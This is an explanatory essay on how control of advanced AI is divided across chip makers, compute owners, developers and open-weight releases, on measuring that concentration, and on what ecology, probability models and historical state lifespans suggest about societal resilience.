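# Who controls advanced AI, and how that affects the long-run resilience of society

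## Who controls advanced AI, and what control means

Advanced AI means artificial intelligence systems that can do much or most of the intellectual work people do. The term covers the strongest models of 2026 and their likely successors. A handful of companies build these models, on chips that even fewer companies design and manufacture, and governments have begun to decide who may buy the chips. Control could stay this concentrated, become more so, or spread to many firms, states, public bodies and private people. The outcome may affect whether a society survives shocks, corrects its mistakes and remains good to live in.

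Power today is very uneven but still fairly spread out. Almost six billion people live in countries without free and fair elections, according to *Extreme power concentration*, a problem profile from the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours. Yet no country earns more than a quarter of world income, and no company earns as much as 1% of it. Rulers and owners have always needed other people to do the work. AI could reduce that need, which is the main reason some people want control of AI to be spread widely. Others think a few careful custodians would be safer, because they worry more about many people having a dangerous technology, or about rivals racing to build it. Both views are hard to assess when "control" means a single thing that somebody either has or lacks.

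A modern AI model consists of billions of numbers, sometimes more than a trillion, called weights, which a developer adjusts during training until the model gives useful answers. Training a model and serving it to millions of users both take a great deal of compute, the industry's word for the chips and data centres on which AI runs. Most leading developers keep their weights private and let customers send in requests over the internet. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights so that anyone can download and run them. An AI system is aligned if it does what the people entitled to direct it intend. A perfectly aligned model controlled by three people does what those three people want, so progress on alignment does not resolve the question of who controls AI and arguably makes it more pressing.

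### Five layers of control

Control over AI is the ability to decide what a system is built to do, who may use it and for what, and who receives the income from it. Different people can hold different parts of that ability.

The owners of chips and data centres decide who can train or run a large model, and they can stop the work of a customer who rents them by cutting off the machines. A holder of the weights can copy the model, run it without asking anyone and train it further. The developer shapes the model's values during training by rewarding some kinds of answer and discouraging others. Later, the developer or a business customer adds standing written instructions that the user usually never sees. Control over access means deciding who may use the model, at what price and for which purposes. Income is the money that customers pay. Chip makers, cloud companies and developers divide it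 in proportions that the other four layers influence but do not fix.

Control of an AI system can be split between companies. Anthropic holds the weights of its Claude models, shapes their values and sets the terms of access, but it owns very little of the hardware and rents most of its compute from Amazon and Google, which also builds a competing model.

Owning any one layer therefore falls short of control in the everyday sense. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to "set plausibly attainable goals" and to achieve them reliably. Its example is a farmer who has a great harvest but cannot cook, and so goes hungry. Control in this sense comes in degrees and always depends on whose control is meant and over what level of goal. A company can control what its chatbot says about medicine but not whether it can afford next year's chips.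 The paper is mainly about humanity losing control to machines, but its definition works just as well for identifying which humans have control.

### Power to, power over

Control over AI matters largely because it brings power. Definitions of power usually start with the German sociologist Max Weber, who described it as the likelihood that a person who has dealings with others can "carry out his own will despite resistance" from them. In *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, Stead and Hobbs loosen Weber's definition slightly, describing power as an actor's ability "to secure outcomes it favours, including over the resistance of others". Weber's definition mostly describes power over other people, but the word "including" means that theirs also covers power to do things whether or not anybody objects.

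AI can give people very different amounts of power to do things and power over others. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes farmers in East Africa who can point a phone at a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis from a model small enough to run on the phone without a signal. This gives the farmers power to diagnose their crops without taking anything from anyone else, and nobody can switch the model off remotely. A farmer who gets the same diagnosis from a company's server has the same power only as long as the company keeps offering the service, which gives the company a little power over the farmer.

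Power over others also has more than one source. The sociologist Michael Mann distinguished four: ideological power, which comes from shaping what people believe and value; economic power, from controlling production and exchange; military power, from organised force; and political power, from running a state. People can convert one into another, as when a rich donor buys influence over a party, but they often get little in return. A senior judge, for example, may have great political authority and only ordinary wealth. AI affects all four. A company that sets the values of a widely used assistant gains some ideological power, and one that sells scarce chips gains economic power. Military and political power depend more on whose instructions the AI systems in an army or ministry follow, and those could come from a different company or a general.

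Stead and Hobbs reserve the phrase "extreme" concentration for cases that meet three conditions: AI lets one actor or a small group acquire great power, they use it to severely disempower most people, and the result becomes entrenched. No chip maker or AI developer in 2026 is close to meeting all three. In a less demanding, everyday sense, control is concentrated when few people can make the decisions about AI and others cannot effectively contest them, which means challenging those who hold power, replacing them or leaving them. Control is distributed when many independent people or bodies hold a real share of the decisions. Most of the difficulty in applying these definitions comes from the words "independent" and "effectively".

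### Where each layer stands in late 2026

TSMC, a Taiwanese company that makes chips designed by other firms, manufactures nearly all the leading AI chips. Counterpoint Research, a market analyst, puts its share of contract chipmaking revenue at 75% in the third quarter of 2026, up from 65% in the second quarter of 2024. TSMC is also said to make about 90% of the world's most advanced chips. News Made Clear's *TSMC makes nowhere near all the world's chips* (2026) traces this claim to the US Department of Commerce, which in April 2024 gave a figure of more than 90% for advanced logic chips, which process information rather than store it. That figure is now somewhat dated. TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026) records that Intel and Samsung both brought chips of the newest generation (2 nanometres) to market in early 2026, ahead of TSMC. Orders have not shifted to them so far, and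 Samsung's share of contract revenue slipped to 6.4% in the third quarter while TSMC's rose. Chen (2026), in *TSMC's chipmaking edge strengthens C.C. Wei's hand*, reports that supply-chain sources were struck by how openly TSMC now asserts its bargaining power, after hearing its October earnings call.

One step up, Nvidia leads among the firms that design AI chips. Stead and Hobbs give it 83% of the market by value in the first quarter of 2026. By November, it supplied about three-fifths of AI computing power, according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia’s rivals, from AMD to Google* (2026). Pricing probably explains part of the gap, since the first figure measures dollar value and the second measures computing power. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a database from a research institute that tracks the inputs to AI, values Nvidia's chips at what customers pay and Google's own chips at what Google pays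 its suppliers, so the same amount of computing power has a higher dollar value when Nvidia sells it. Nvidia's lead may also be shrinking. AMD and Google were already winning over customers before Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned in the autumn, according to The Information's *AMD and Google Chip Away at Nvidia as Huang Exit Shakes Customers*.

The companies that own the finished machines also have control over advanced AI. Epoch AI measures compute in H100-equivalents, each matching the rated computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Google owns about 5 million of these, roughly a quarter of the world total. Microsoft has just under 3.5 million and Amazon roughly 2.5 million. Stead and Hobbs write that these three companies control over two-thirds of global AI compute. That looks too high, because their combined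 11 million is about 55% of the roughly 20 million that chip firms had sold by the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the three companies plus Meta and Oracle held 71% in the last quarter of 2025. The same five held 63% at the start of 2024.

Chinese companies together owned just over 5%, not counting smuggled chips or computing rented abroad. Government policy contributed to that low share, since a state can have considerable control over the chip layer without owning any chips. After the US tightened its export controls, official Nvidia sales to China paused, and Huawei overtook Nvidia as the main source of AI computing power there.

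The laboratories that build the best-known models mostly rent the chips they use. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates what five American developers were using in December 2025: OpenAI about 1.74 million H100-equivalents, Google DeepMind 1.58 million, Anthropic 1.19 million, Meta's laboratory 1 million and SpaceXAI 0.6 million. The error bars are wide, and either OpenAI or DeepMind could have been using the most. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly everything. SpaceX now rents some of its capacity to Anthropic and Google, both rivals of its own AI division. Even a laboratory with a rich parent cannot count on the parent's chips, since Google leases much of its compute to outsiders or uses it for other internal purposes. Still, these five companies choose the values and set the terms of access for a large share of the world's AI use. OpenAI alone serves around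 one billion people. Within each company, the board may make these choices, or founders who hold most of the votes may make them.

Open-weight models are the main counterweight to closed models. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) distinguishes open weights, a file anyone can run, from open source, which also includes the training data and code that others need to study or rebuild the model. Mozilla examined sixteen notable open releases in August 2026, and none included the full recipe for its data. Open models are nonetheless close to closed ones in capability. On 1 September 2026, closed models held the top four places on the Artificial Analysis index, a composite of many tests, and open models held the next four.

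How closely open models follow closed ones depends on the task. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best open models had trailed the closed frontier by an average of four months since January. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) counts the days between a closed model reaching a score and an open one matching it. On 3 December, it put the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind. The lag is longer in hacking and cyber defence, at six to seven months according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. The British government's AI institute found a similar range of four to seven months, as Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reported in August. All of these comparisons use publicly released models, and the laboratories keep stronger ones for internal use. A lag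 in months also doesn't show by itself how large the gap in ability is, because four months could cover much more progress if the rate jumped.

The largest visible stream of income goes to the chip designer, Nvidia. *Squeezing Neoclouds Pushes NVIDIA Back Toward Its Rivals* (Tunguz, 2026), a venture capitalist's analysis, puts its data-centre revenue at $107.6 billion for a single quarter. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) estimates that Anthropic's sales were running at more than $65 billion a year in August. Of Nvidia's quarterly revenue, $60.1 billion came from the giant cloud companies, which are designing their own chips to replace Nvidia's. The other $47.5 billion came from AI laboratories and smaller cloud firms, which are not developing their own chips and rely on Nvidia for financing. When Nvidia tightened its terms, these smaller buyers' share of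 its sales fell from 45.3% to 44.1%. The change was small, but it illustrates how a chip seller's decisions can shape who owns compute.

### Putting a number on concentration

Economists usually measure the concentration of a market with the Herfindahl index. Take each firm's market share in per cent, square it, and add up the squares:

H = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

Squaring makes large shares count for much more than small ones. In a market with four firms holding 40, 30, 20 and 10%, the index is 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000. A monopoly scores 100², or 10,000, and a market of very many tiny firms scores close to zero. If n firms all have the same share, the index is 10,000/n, so dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same result. For the four firms above, that number is about 3.3. In their 2023 merger guidelines, American antitrust agencies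 classify a market as "highly concentrated" if its index is above 1,800.

Nvidia's 83% share contributes 83² = 6,889 to the sum of squared shares. The remaining 17% can add at most 289, if a single rival holds all of it. The same calculation gives mixed results for the other figures.

| Market | Largest shares (%) | Herfindahl index | Equivalent number of equal firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract chipmaking, by revenue, Q3 2026 | 75, 6, 5, 4, 3 | about 5,700 | 1.8 |
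| AI chips, by value, Q1 2026 | 83 | at least 6,889 | at most 1.5 |
| AI chips, by computing power, November 2026 | 60 | at least 3,600 | at most 2.8 |
| Ownership of AI compute, end of 2025 | 25, 17, 13, 11, 5 | about 1,250 | 8 |
| Compute used by the five American laboratories, as shares of their joint total, December 2025 | 28, 26, 19, 16, 10 | about 2,200 | 4.5 |

Ownership of data centres is concentrated well below the antitrust threshold, but the market for supplying them is close to a monopoly. The choice of unit matters almost as much as the choice of market, since Nvidia's minimum score nearly halves when measured in computing power instead of dollars. The last row overstates the five laboratories' importance because it leaves out every Chinese developer.

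A deeper limitation of the index for this purpose is that it treats each layer as a separate market, even though the layers depend on one another. If Google's chips took half of Nvidia's business tomorrow, the score for chip design would fall sharply, but TSMC's position might not change at all, since it makes chips for Nvidia's competitors too. Market shares also don't show whether anyone can contest the decisions of the company that holds them, so that has to be judged from specific cases.

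### Hard cases

Suppose fifty independent companies build advanced AI, and all of them buy their chips from one supplier. The supplier cannot directly choose what any model says, but it can choose who gets to compete, and customers with no alternative will accept many conditions. If it stopped deliveries to a developer, the developer's existing chips would keep working, since AI chips generally last for several years. But the world's stock of chips grows so quickly that the last two years of shipments make up most of it, so a developer without new chips would soon fall well behind the others. (A cloud company could stop the same developer's work in an afternoon.) Control over values and access is distributed in this world, but the supplier could undo much of that distribution by using its concentrated control over chips.

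A country whose only AI developer is a public project answerable to parliament has a concentrated market, but control need not be concentrated. Its Herfindahl index is 10,000, the maximum. Yet if members of parliament can find out what the project is doing, change its instructions, dismiss its directors and cut its budget, then many people share the decisions and many more can contest them. Under the definition, control is not concentrated as long as they can use these powers effectively. 80,000 Hours describes a hypothetical American case in which oversight stops being effective. The government pools all AI development under an oversight council, and the leading company, Apex, takes three of the nine seats and also supplies the council's security systems, data analysis and AI advisers. When the president proposes to block an Apex merger, the council's own economic models predict disaster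 and the proposal dies. The council still has its formal powers, but it depends on Apex for the information it needs to use them. A real project could guard against this by letting outsiders examine its work, and there is at least one small precedent. Mozilla describes a Swiss public consortium that trained a national model on public supercomputers and released the weights, data and code.

Free weights that few people can afford to run may already be the most common of these situations. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, fills a terabyte of memory, so just loading it takes thirteen H100 chips, which hold 80 gigabytes each. People who cannot buy that hardware can still pay a company to run the model for them. Cloutier and colleagues note that Fireworks, which runs open models for others, processes over 40 trillion tokens (word fragments) a day, twice what OpenAI's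 service for software developers was handling at the end of March. The hardware barrier also falls with time. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes a finding from August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the frontier within a year or less. Free weights reliably allow a user who dislikes one host to take the same model to another, and the original developer cannot withdraw the model or quietly change its values. But they do not spread the capacity to run a million copies at once, which stays with the owners of compute.

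In the last case, everybody uses one company's model. One team decides how the model answers everyone and can change those answers overnight, and one company collects the income. Stead and Hobbs list this as a route to concentrated power, in which a developer makes its systems available to all and still captures almost all the economic benefit. Users can do a great deal with the model but have very little say over it. How bad that is depends on the alternatives. With an open model three or four months behind, a company that raised its prices steeply or bent its answers to suit its owners would lose customers to something nearly as good, and knowing this restrains it. That restraint depends on the firms that publish strong weights, many of them Chinese, continuing to do so, and any of them can stop with its next model.

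## What it means for a society to be resilient

Resilience is a society's capacity to absorb shocks, recover from them, and notice and correct its own errors. Suppose a criminal group uses AI to attack a country's hospitals. Hospitals that have patched their software and can quickly cut off infected machines will close fewer wards, and those with offline backups will recover sooner. If the health ministry then replaces the old systems that let the attackers in, it corrects an error. Error correction also covers mistakes that no attack has exposed, as when an auditor notices that the ministry has been buying the wrong software for years and the ministry stops.

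Resistance alone is not enough, because some shocks get through. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued that accidents are "normal" in systems whose parts interact in ways nobody can foresee and have little slack between them. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) applies this argument to AI agents, which act very fast and which firms are adding to already complicated systems. Jackson argues that a country that loses the race to build advanced AI could still come out ahead if it limits the damage from AI accidents better than the winner does.

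Nobody has a good way to measure the resilience of a whole society yet, although Singapore AISI's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), a list of research priorities, gives the subject its own chapter. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues, 2025) separately assesses a country's vulnerability (background conditions, such as poor public health, that make harm more likely), its capacity to cope in an emergency, and its longer-term policies for reducing risk. A trial of the framework on Australia found room for improvement in medical stockpiles, among other things, but could not determine whether Australia was resilient enough, because no one has defined an ideal to compare it with.

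### Fast return and lasting persistence

*Resilience and Stability of Ecological Systems* (Holling, 1973) distinguishes two properties that ecologists had tended to conflate. Stability is the ability to return to equilibrium after a disturbance, and a system is more stable the faster it returns and the less it fluctuates. Resilience is the ability to absorb change and persist. A system can be very resilient but not very stable, or the reverse.

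Holling's main example is the forest of eastern Canada. The spruce budworm, an insect that feeds on the trees, is extremely rare for decades at a time because predators and parasites keep its numbers down. When several unusually dry years coincide with a forest full of mature fir, the budworm escapes that control and kills most of the mature fir, then its population collapses for lack of food. This has happened six times since the early 1700s. Between outbreaks fir crowds out spruce and birch, which recover during the outbreaks. Holling thinks these wild fluctuations are why the same species continue to live there together.

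The limits of resilience can be hard to see in advance. A small crater lake in Italy stayed in much the same unproductive state for more than 1,500 years, while the land around it changed from steppe to grassland to forest. Around 171 BC the Romans built the Via Cassia, a road that slightly altered the area's water flow, and the lake's whole ecosystem changed. *Ecological resilience* (2016), a short definition from the US Geological Survey, mentions a human parallel in a thriving city that falls into a poverty trap. The impoverished city may be quite resilient too, in the sense that it is hard to shift out of its new state.

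Holling (1996), in *Engineering Resilience versus Ecological Resilience*, argued that managers who force a system to stay constant often wear down its capacity to absorb change. On the grasslands of east and south Africa, wild herds grazed intensely for short periods. Each burst of grazing favoured deep-rooted grasses that survive drought, and the pauses favoured more productive grasses that don't. Ranchers replaced this pattern with steady, moderate grazing by cattle. This constantly favoured the productive grasses and the land yielded more, until a drought that the old mixture would have survived turned the grassland to shrubs.

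Strong central control can sometimes work well. Holling gives the example of birds and mammals, which hold their body temperature nearly constant, close to the lethal limit, and have been extraordinarily successful. They can survive a range of internal temperatures of only about 20°C, against about 40°C for land animals that don't regulate theirs, but the benefits of regulation have evidently outweighed this disadvantage. The grassland example makes it plausible that a government that suppresses every small disturbance makes a large one more likely, possibly because variety is lost. It doesn't show how often this happens in politics, since people can see a drought coming and argue about what to do.

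### Noticing and correcting errors

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) defines resilience to AI as the capacity to adapt, and describes adaptation as a repeating cycle of identifying risks, choosing responses, and then carrying them out and measuring whether they worked. Any step can fail. With smoking, society took decades to act after people widely understood the harm, so the failure was mostly in carrying out the response.

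Chin and colleagues describe a similar loop of sensing, deciding and intervening, and add that whoever is in control must also be able to change the goal. Otherwise, every part of the loop can work while the goal stays wrong. For example, a planning ministry might track steel output perfectly and make up every shortfall within a week, even though the country needs less steel and more housing.

Concentrated control can make a society more resilient in some ways and less in others. One authority can often intervene faster than a dozen that have to agree. But its officials may hide bad news from a superior who can end their careers, and if the superior has chosen the wrong goal, nobody else may have the power to change it. Contestability matters for resilience mainly because it lets voters, courts or rival firms act on a mistake that the people in charge don't see or won't admit.

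Changing course can also mean giving up what people were trying to preserve. Gandhi and colleagues point to a tension between coping, which keeps a system's structure and identity intact, and deeper adaptation, which may require a different structure. Whether a society is resilient therefore depends on what is supposed to last, such as its government, constitution or population.

### Durability, stability and welfare

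Durability is how long a social order lasts, whether or not it is good for those who live in it. Archaeologists who count the centuries that a state survived are measuring durability. Welfare is how well people's lives go. Resilience differs from durability, welfare and stability, although the four are easy to confuse because they often occur together. Some hypothetical societies help to distinguish them.

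Imagine a dynasty that has ruled for two hundred years. Its police end every protest within a day, and its engineers rebuild every bridge after a flood. It is durable and stable, and it has some resilience, because it recovers well from floods. But its canals are slowly filling the fields with salt, and the last official who said so went to prison. The next bad harvest may bring down a state that looked permanent. Suppose the emperor then starts rewarding honest reports and fixes the canals. The dynasty is now considerably more resilient, but its subjects are no freer. There are good reasons to object to such a government, but it may be wrong to predict that it will soon collapse.

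A republic that has had forty governments in sixty years is politically unstable by Holling's definition. Yet its constitution has lasted throughout, and when one government adopted a ruinous housing policy, voters removed the ministers and the policy within two years. Turnover made this republic more resilient because it let voters correct a mistake. It wouldn't do so if each new government cancelled the flood defences that the last one had started, because those changes wouldn't correct anything.

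Conversely, a society can fail to be resilient and still leave later generations better off. Suppose an empire that taxes away half of every harvest collapses during a drought. The cities empty and many people die, but two generations later the villagers keep their grain and eat better than their grandparents did. The empire was not resilient, the villages probably were, and average welfare among the living has risen. That average leaves out everyone who died, so it isn't enough to judge whether the collapse was a good thing. The example is also a poor guide to a collapse today, because people in a modern city without power or deliveries would have no grain of their own to eat.

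### When one survivor is enough

A simple probability model captures part of the disagreement over who should control AI. Suppose a society has n independent centres, which might be countries, regions or groups of firms, and any one of them could carry civilisation on if the others failed. Each centre fails within some period with probability p. Independent probabilities multiply, so the chance that all the centres fail is

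pⁿ

If five centres each have a 20% chance of failing, independently of one another, the chance that all five will fail is 0.2⁵ = 0.00032, or about 0.03%. A single centre would have to be 625 times less likely to fail than each of these to match that.

*Survival Strategies* (Eubanks, 2008) applies the same logic to computer backups. A lone hard drive with a constant yearly risk of failure will fail eventually. Someone who adds a drive every year and replaces any that break has about a 29% chance of keeping the data forever, even if each drive has only a 50% chance of surviving a given year. Replacing what fails makes a large difference. If five centres each face a 20% risk per decade and nobody rebuilds the ones that fail, the chance of losing all five within a century is 57%. If the survivors rebuild the others at the end of every decade, it is 0.3%. Having many centres is therefore far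 more useful to a society that can also rebuild the ones it loses.

All of this depends on independence. Engineers worry about common-cause failures, in which one cause disables many seemingly separate parts, because they can defeat the purpose of having backups. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, credit the nuclear industry with leading the work on them, beginning with an American reactor safety study in 1975. Let c be the probability of a shared cause that destroys every centre. Either it strikes, or it doesn't (with probability 1 − c) and all the centres may still fail separately. The total risk is

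c + (1 − c)pⁿ

If c, the chance that all the centres fail together, is 5%, the risk of losing all five rises from 0.03% to about 5%, and having fifty centres would hardly lower it. Countries that all run their AI on the same few models or chips may be in this position, however many countries there are. Over longer periods, Eubanks finds that any constant yearly risk of losing all the drives together reduces the chance of keeping the data forever to zero.

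Holling (1973) recounts an experiment that illustrates independence. Researchers kept a predatory mite in an enclosure with the plant-eating mite it hunts. When both could move freely, their numbers swung more and more widely. When barriers slowed movement between parts of the enclosure, both species persisted. A population could die out in one patch but survive in others, and mites from those patches could resettle the empty one. Complete isolation would have prevented this resettling, so some contact between centres is useful even though it can also spread trouble.

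Distance doesn't guarantee independence either. *Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth* (2026), a paper about settlements in space, argues that separation protects only against particular kinds of disaster, and only if the settlement has its own reserves and can replace what wears out. It also calculates how much protection is lost to delay. In its example, a disaster has a 1% chance of happening in the next century, and a settlement would survive it nine times out of ten. The settlement would reduce the risk of losing everyone by 0.9 percentage points if it could manage without Earth from the start, but by only 0.63 points if it needed thirty years to reach that stage. By the same reasoning, a country that has just begun to build its own AI industry should not count towards n yet.

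### When one culprit is enough

The arithmetic reverses if any one of n actors can ruin everyone. Let q be the probability that a given actor does so within some period, on purpose or by accident. Everyone survives only if all n actors avoid it, which has a probability of (1 − q)ⁿ, so the risk of ruin is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

With q at 0.1%, the risk is 0.5% for five actors and 63% for a thousand.

| Number of centres or actors | All centres fail, independently (p = 20%) | All centres fail, with a shared cause (c = 5%) | At least one actor ruins everyone (q = 0.1%) |
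|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 24% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 4% | 8.8% | 0.2% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 5.0% | 0.5% |
| 10 | 0.00001% | 5.0% | 1.0% |
| 100 | practically 0 | 5.0% | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | practically 0 | 5.0% | 63% |

*Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (Sotos, 2017) uses this formula to estimate how long a civilisation lasts once many people can end it. If each of n actors has a yearly probability q of ending civilisation, the median survival time is roughly 0.7/(nq) years. At a probability of 0.1%, this gives about 140 years for five actors and about eight months for a thousand. Sotos puts the number of actors who could end civilisation with nuclear weapons at about two, the leaders of the United States and Russia. For biotechnology, Sotos counts the scientists who published five or more papers involving genetic techniques over eight years, and gets about 180,000. If each of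 them could end civilisation, a median survival time of even a century would require a yearly probability per person of about one in 26 million. This illustrates how rare malice or carelessness would have to be in such a large group, but it is far from a forecast, because the count stands in for people who could exploit some technique that nobody has described yet.

Actors also differ in how dangerous they are. *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021) extends the formula by converting each actor into an equivalent number of standard ones. An actor with a 10% chance of ending civilisation counts for about a hundred actors with a 0.1% chance. Two actors, one of them reckless, can therefore be more dangerous than fifty careful ones, and restricting access helps much less if reckless actors keep it.

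### Societies that contain both

Distributing a capability among more actors makes a society more resilient when only one of them needs to survive for the society to carry on, but restricting it is safer when any one of them could cause a disaster. Real societies face both situations, sometimes with the same organisation. A laboratory that could produce a vaccine when foreign supplies fail may also be able to produce a pathogen. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's "vulnerable world hypothesis" is roughly the worry that some invention will give very many people the power to cause a disaster of that kind.

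If n bodies can each sustain civilisation alone and each can also ruin it, civilisation survives when none of them ruins it and at least one keeps working. If each body independently has a probability p of failing and q of ruining civilisation, the probability of survival is (1 − q)ⁿ(1 − pⁿ). With p at 20% and q at 0.1%, the risk of losing everything is about 20% with one body, falls to a minimum of 0.53% with five, then rises to 1% with ten and 63% with a thousand. If q is 1% instead, the best number is three. A shared cause of failure whose probability doesn't depend on n increases the risk for every n but doesn't change the best number.

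These inputs are made up, so the result doesn't show that the world needs exactly five AI developers. The calculation mostly shows how much the result depends on assuming that anyone with one power also has the other. If a government could give many people the means to keep hospitals, farms and power grids running without also giving them the means to cause a catastrophe, n could be large in one formula and small in the other. Better defences have a similar effect, because n in Sotos's model excludes actors whose attacks would fail. People who favour open access to AI and people who favour restricting it often disagree about how far the two powers can be separated.

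### Limits of the model

The independence assumption is doubtful for culprits as well as centres. One state's attack may provoke another's, and a terrorist may copy a method from the news. Actors can also watch and deter one another, which makes a group safer than the formula implies.

The probabilities probably change with n. Ten companies racing to release a product may each take more risks than one company with no rivals, so q could rise with n. It could also fall if rivals expose each other's mistakes. Splitting a country's engineers among twenty small centres might leave each centre too weak to survive alone, which would raise p. The model also leaves out near misses, although a society that notices one and changes its behaviour can lower its later risk. The model therefore covers redundancy, and recovery when rebuilding is included, but almost no error correction.

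Finally, the model measures only whether a society survives, not how good that survival is. Suppose a ruler disarms everyone else and builds a hundred well-stocked cities, all under the same command. If the ruler is careful, q is tiny and applies to only one actor, while pⁿ is close to zero. This world would score as safer than almost any free society, even if its order were locked in so that its people could never reverse it.

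## Whether societies with shared power have lasted longer

Many people who want control of AI to be spread widely believe that societies last longer when more people share power. Archaeologists and historians can partly test this belief by studying past societies. They mostly measure how long societies lasted, because it is easier to work out when people left a city than how well its council handled a drought. This is only indirect evidence of resilience, but if shared power makes societies much more resilient, those societies should also tend to last longer.

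### Twenty-four early cities

*Sustainability and duration of early central places in prehispanic Mesoamerica* (Feinman, Carballo and colleagues, 2023) compares 24 towns and cities that rose to prominence in what is now Mexico between 1000 and 300 BCE. It scores each from 0 to 3 for how collective its government was, with up to one point each for its economy, leadership and architecture. A city that relied on local taxes and labour, had no conspicuous ruler and built open plazas would score 3. One that relied on war booty or trade in precious goods, put up monuments to individual rulers and housed them in a palace would score 0. The paper then counts how many years each place remained the main settlement in its region.

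The cities lasted just over 600 years on average. Monte Albán, in the Valley of Oaxaca, lasted 1,300 years and Cantona 1,050, and both had collective governments. The two cities with the lowest scores, La Venta and Tres Zapotes, were somewhat shorter-lived than the others. But Monte Negro, a compact hilltop city like Monte Albán whose factions also seem to have shared power, lasted only 200 years.

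Geography may explain part of the difference. Monte Negro had rivals of similar size 25 to 30 kilometres away, while Monte Albán's nearest was at least 100 kilometres away, across high mountains. Places without close rivals lasted over two centuries longer on average, and no city that lasted more than 700 years had a close rival. The longest-lived cities also had terraces of houses with shared retaining walls, which neighbours had to cooperate to maintain.

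The sample has only 24 places, and nearly all had fairly collective governments, which leaves just two clear cases of personal rule for comparison. Each place also gets a single score for many centuries, although Monte Albán moved towards personal rule as it lost its hold on the region. It's hard to tell whether that change caused the decline or resulted from it. The study doesn't generalise its findings even to the rest of Mesoamerica.

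Collective government is also different from having many independent centres of power. Cities with one central plaza lasted somewhat longer on average than cities with several separate complexes, which may have belonged to semi-independent factions. The most durable arrangement may therefore have been a single government that many people could influence. A single public AI project answerable to parliament resembles that arrangement more than many competing AI companies do.

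### Thirty states around the world

Blanton, Feinman and colleagues (2020), in *Moral Collapse and State Failure*, scored a worldwide sample of 30 premodern states for "good government", which covered public goods such as roads and granaries, an administration that listened to complaints and punished corruption, and limits on rulers' power. They also estimated how long each state kept its main policies. The average was 166 years for states with good government and 152 for the more authoritarian ones, a difference that is not statistically significant.

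A sample this small could detect only an enormous effect. Suppose each state faces the same risk of ending every year. The standard deviation of lifetimes is then equal to their average, or about 160 years here. With fifteen states in each group, the standard error of the difference between the two averages is

160 × √(1/15 + 1/15) ≈ 58 years

The averages would have to differ by about 115 years, or 1.96 standard errors, to reach statistical significance. Reliably detecting a true difference of 14 years would take roughly 2,000 states in each group, and the largest database of state lifespans has about 440 in total. So the result gives little support to the idea that shared power helps states last, but doesn't refute it.

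States with good government had fewer tax revolts, factional fights and succession crises than authoritarian states. But in a comparison of only 19 states, most of the well-governed ones suffered severe losses of population and farming when they fell, while most of the authoritarian ones suffered minor losses. Blanton and colleagues suggest that good governments tied their regions together with roads and markets, and that these connections weakened when the state failed. Such governments also depended on taxpayers, who stopped cooperating once they lost trust in their leaders. Rulers who lived on income from mines or private estates were less vulnerable to this loss of trust.

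They illustrate this with Ming China, Mughal India, the Roman Empire of the first two centuries and the Republic of Venice. In Rome, a line of mostly dutiful emperors ended with Commodus, who neglected the government to fight as a gladiator. Nobody could legally remove him, so conspirators killed him, and more than a century of crisis followed. Venice could impeach its chief magistrate, the doge, and it kept to its principles far longer than the others, until about 1600. In the 1620s, the family of Doge Giovanni Corner openly broke the rules. The council responsible did little, and Venice rewarded it with more power.

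This fits the idea that contestability matters and can decay while the formal rules stay in place. But these four cases were picked because failures of leadership explained them well, so they can't show how common such failures are. Three of the four were also monarchies. A high score for good government partly reflects rulers who served the public well, and an emperor can do that without sharing much power.

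### How states age

Other researchers have asked how a state's risk of ending changes with its age. They use survival analysis, a method from medicine and engineering that estimates the hazard, meaning the probability that a state which has reached a given age will end in the following year. If the hazard is a constant h, the share of states that reach age t is

e^(−ht)

and the average lifetime is 1/h. At 0.5% a year, states last 200 years on average, 37% of them reach that age and 14% reach 400. An old state is then exactly as safe as a new one. An earlier study of 42 ancient empires found this pattern, according to Kemp (2024), in *The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset*.

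*The vulnerability of aging states* (Scheffer et al., 2023) found a different pattern in a larger sample. A state's risk of ending rose for about the first two centuries and then levelled off, which allowed a few states to last for millennia. Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse* describes the sample as 324 premodern states over five millennia. The website Resilience reports that a separate database of 291 societies gave similar results. The pattern also appeared in Europe, the Americas and China, where dynasties rarely lasted more than about 300 years.

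The analysis doesn't compare forms of government, so it can't show that shared power slows ageing in states. It suggests that something wears states down over a couple of centuries. Possible causes are worn-out land, growing inequality and institutions that extract wealth for a few. Part of the pattern could also come from gaps in the records. Historians are less likely to remember a state that lasted five years, which would make young states look safer than they were. If some states were sturdier from the start, the fragile ones would have ended first, so the average risk of collapse among the survivors could level off even if no state became safer with age.

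The definition of an ending also matters. Kemp's database, from which Scheffer and colleagues drew their main sample, treats a state as ended when a dynasty falls or when Rome changes from a republic to an empire. CSER, the Cambridge research centre where Kemp built the database, advises users that many of these endings were not collapses or disasters. The centre also offers a stricter version that counts only states that lost their independence for more than 25 years.

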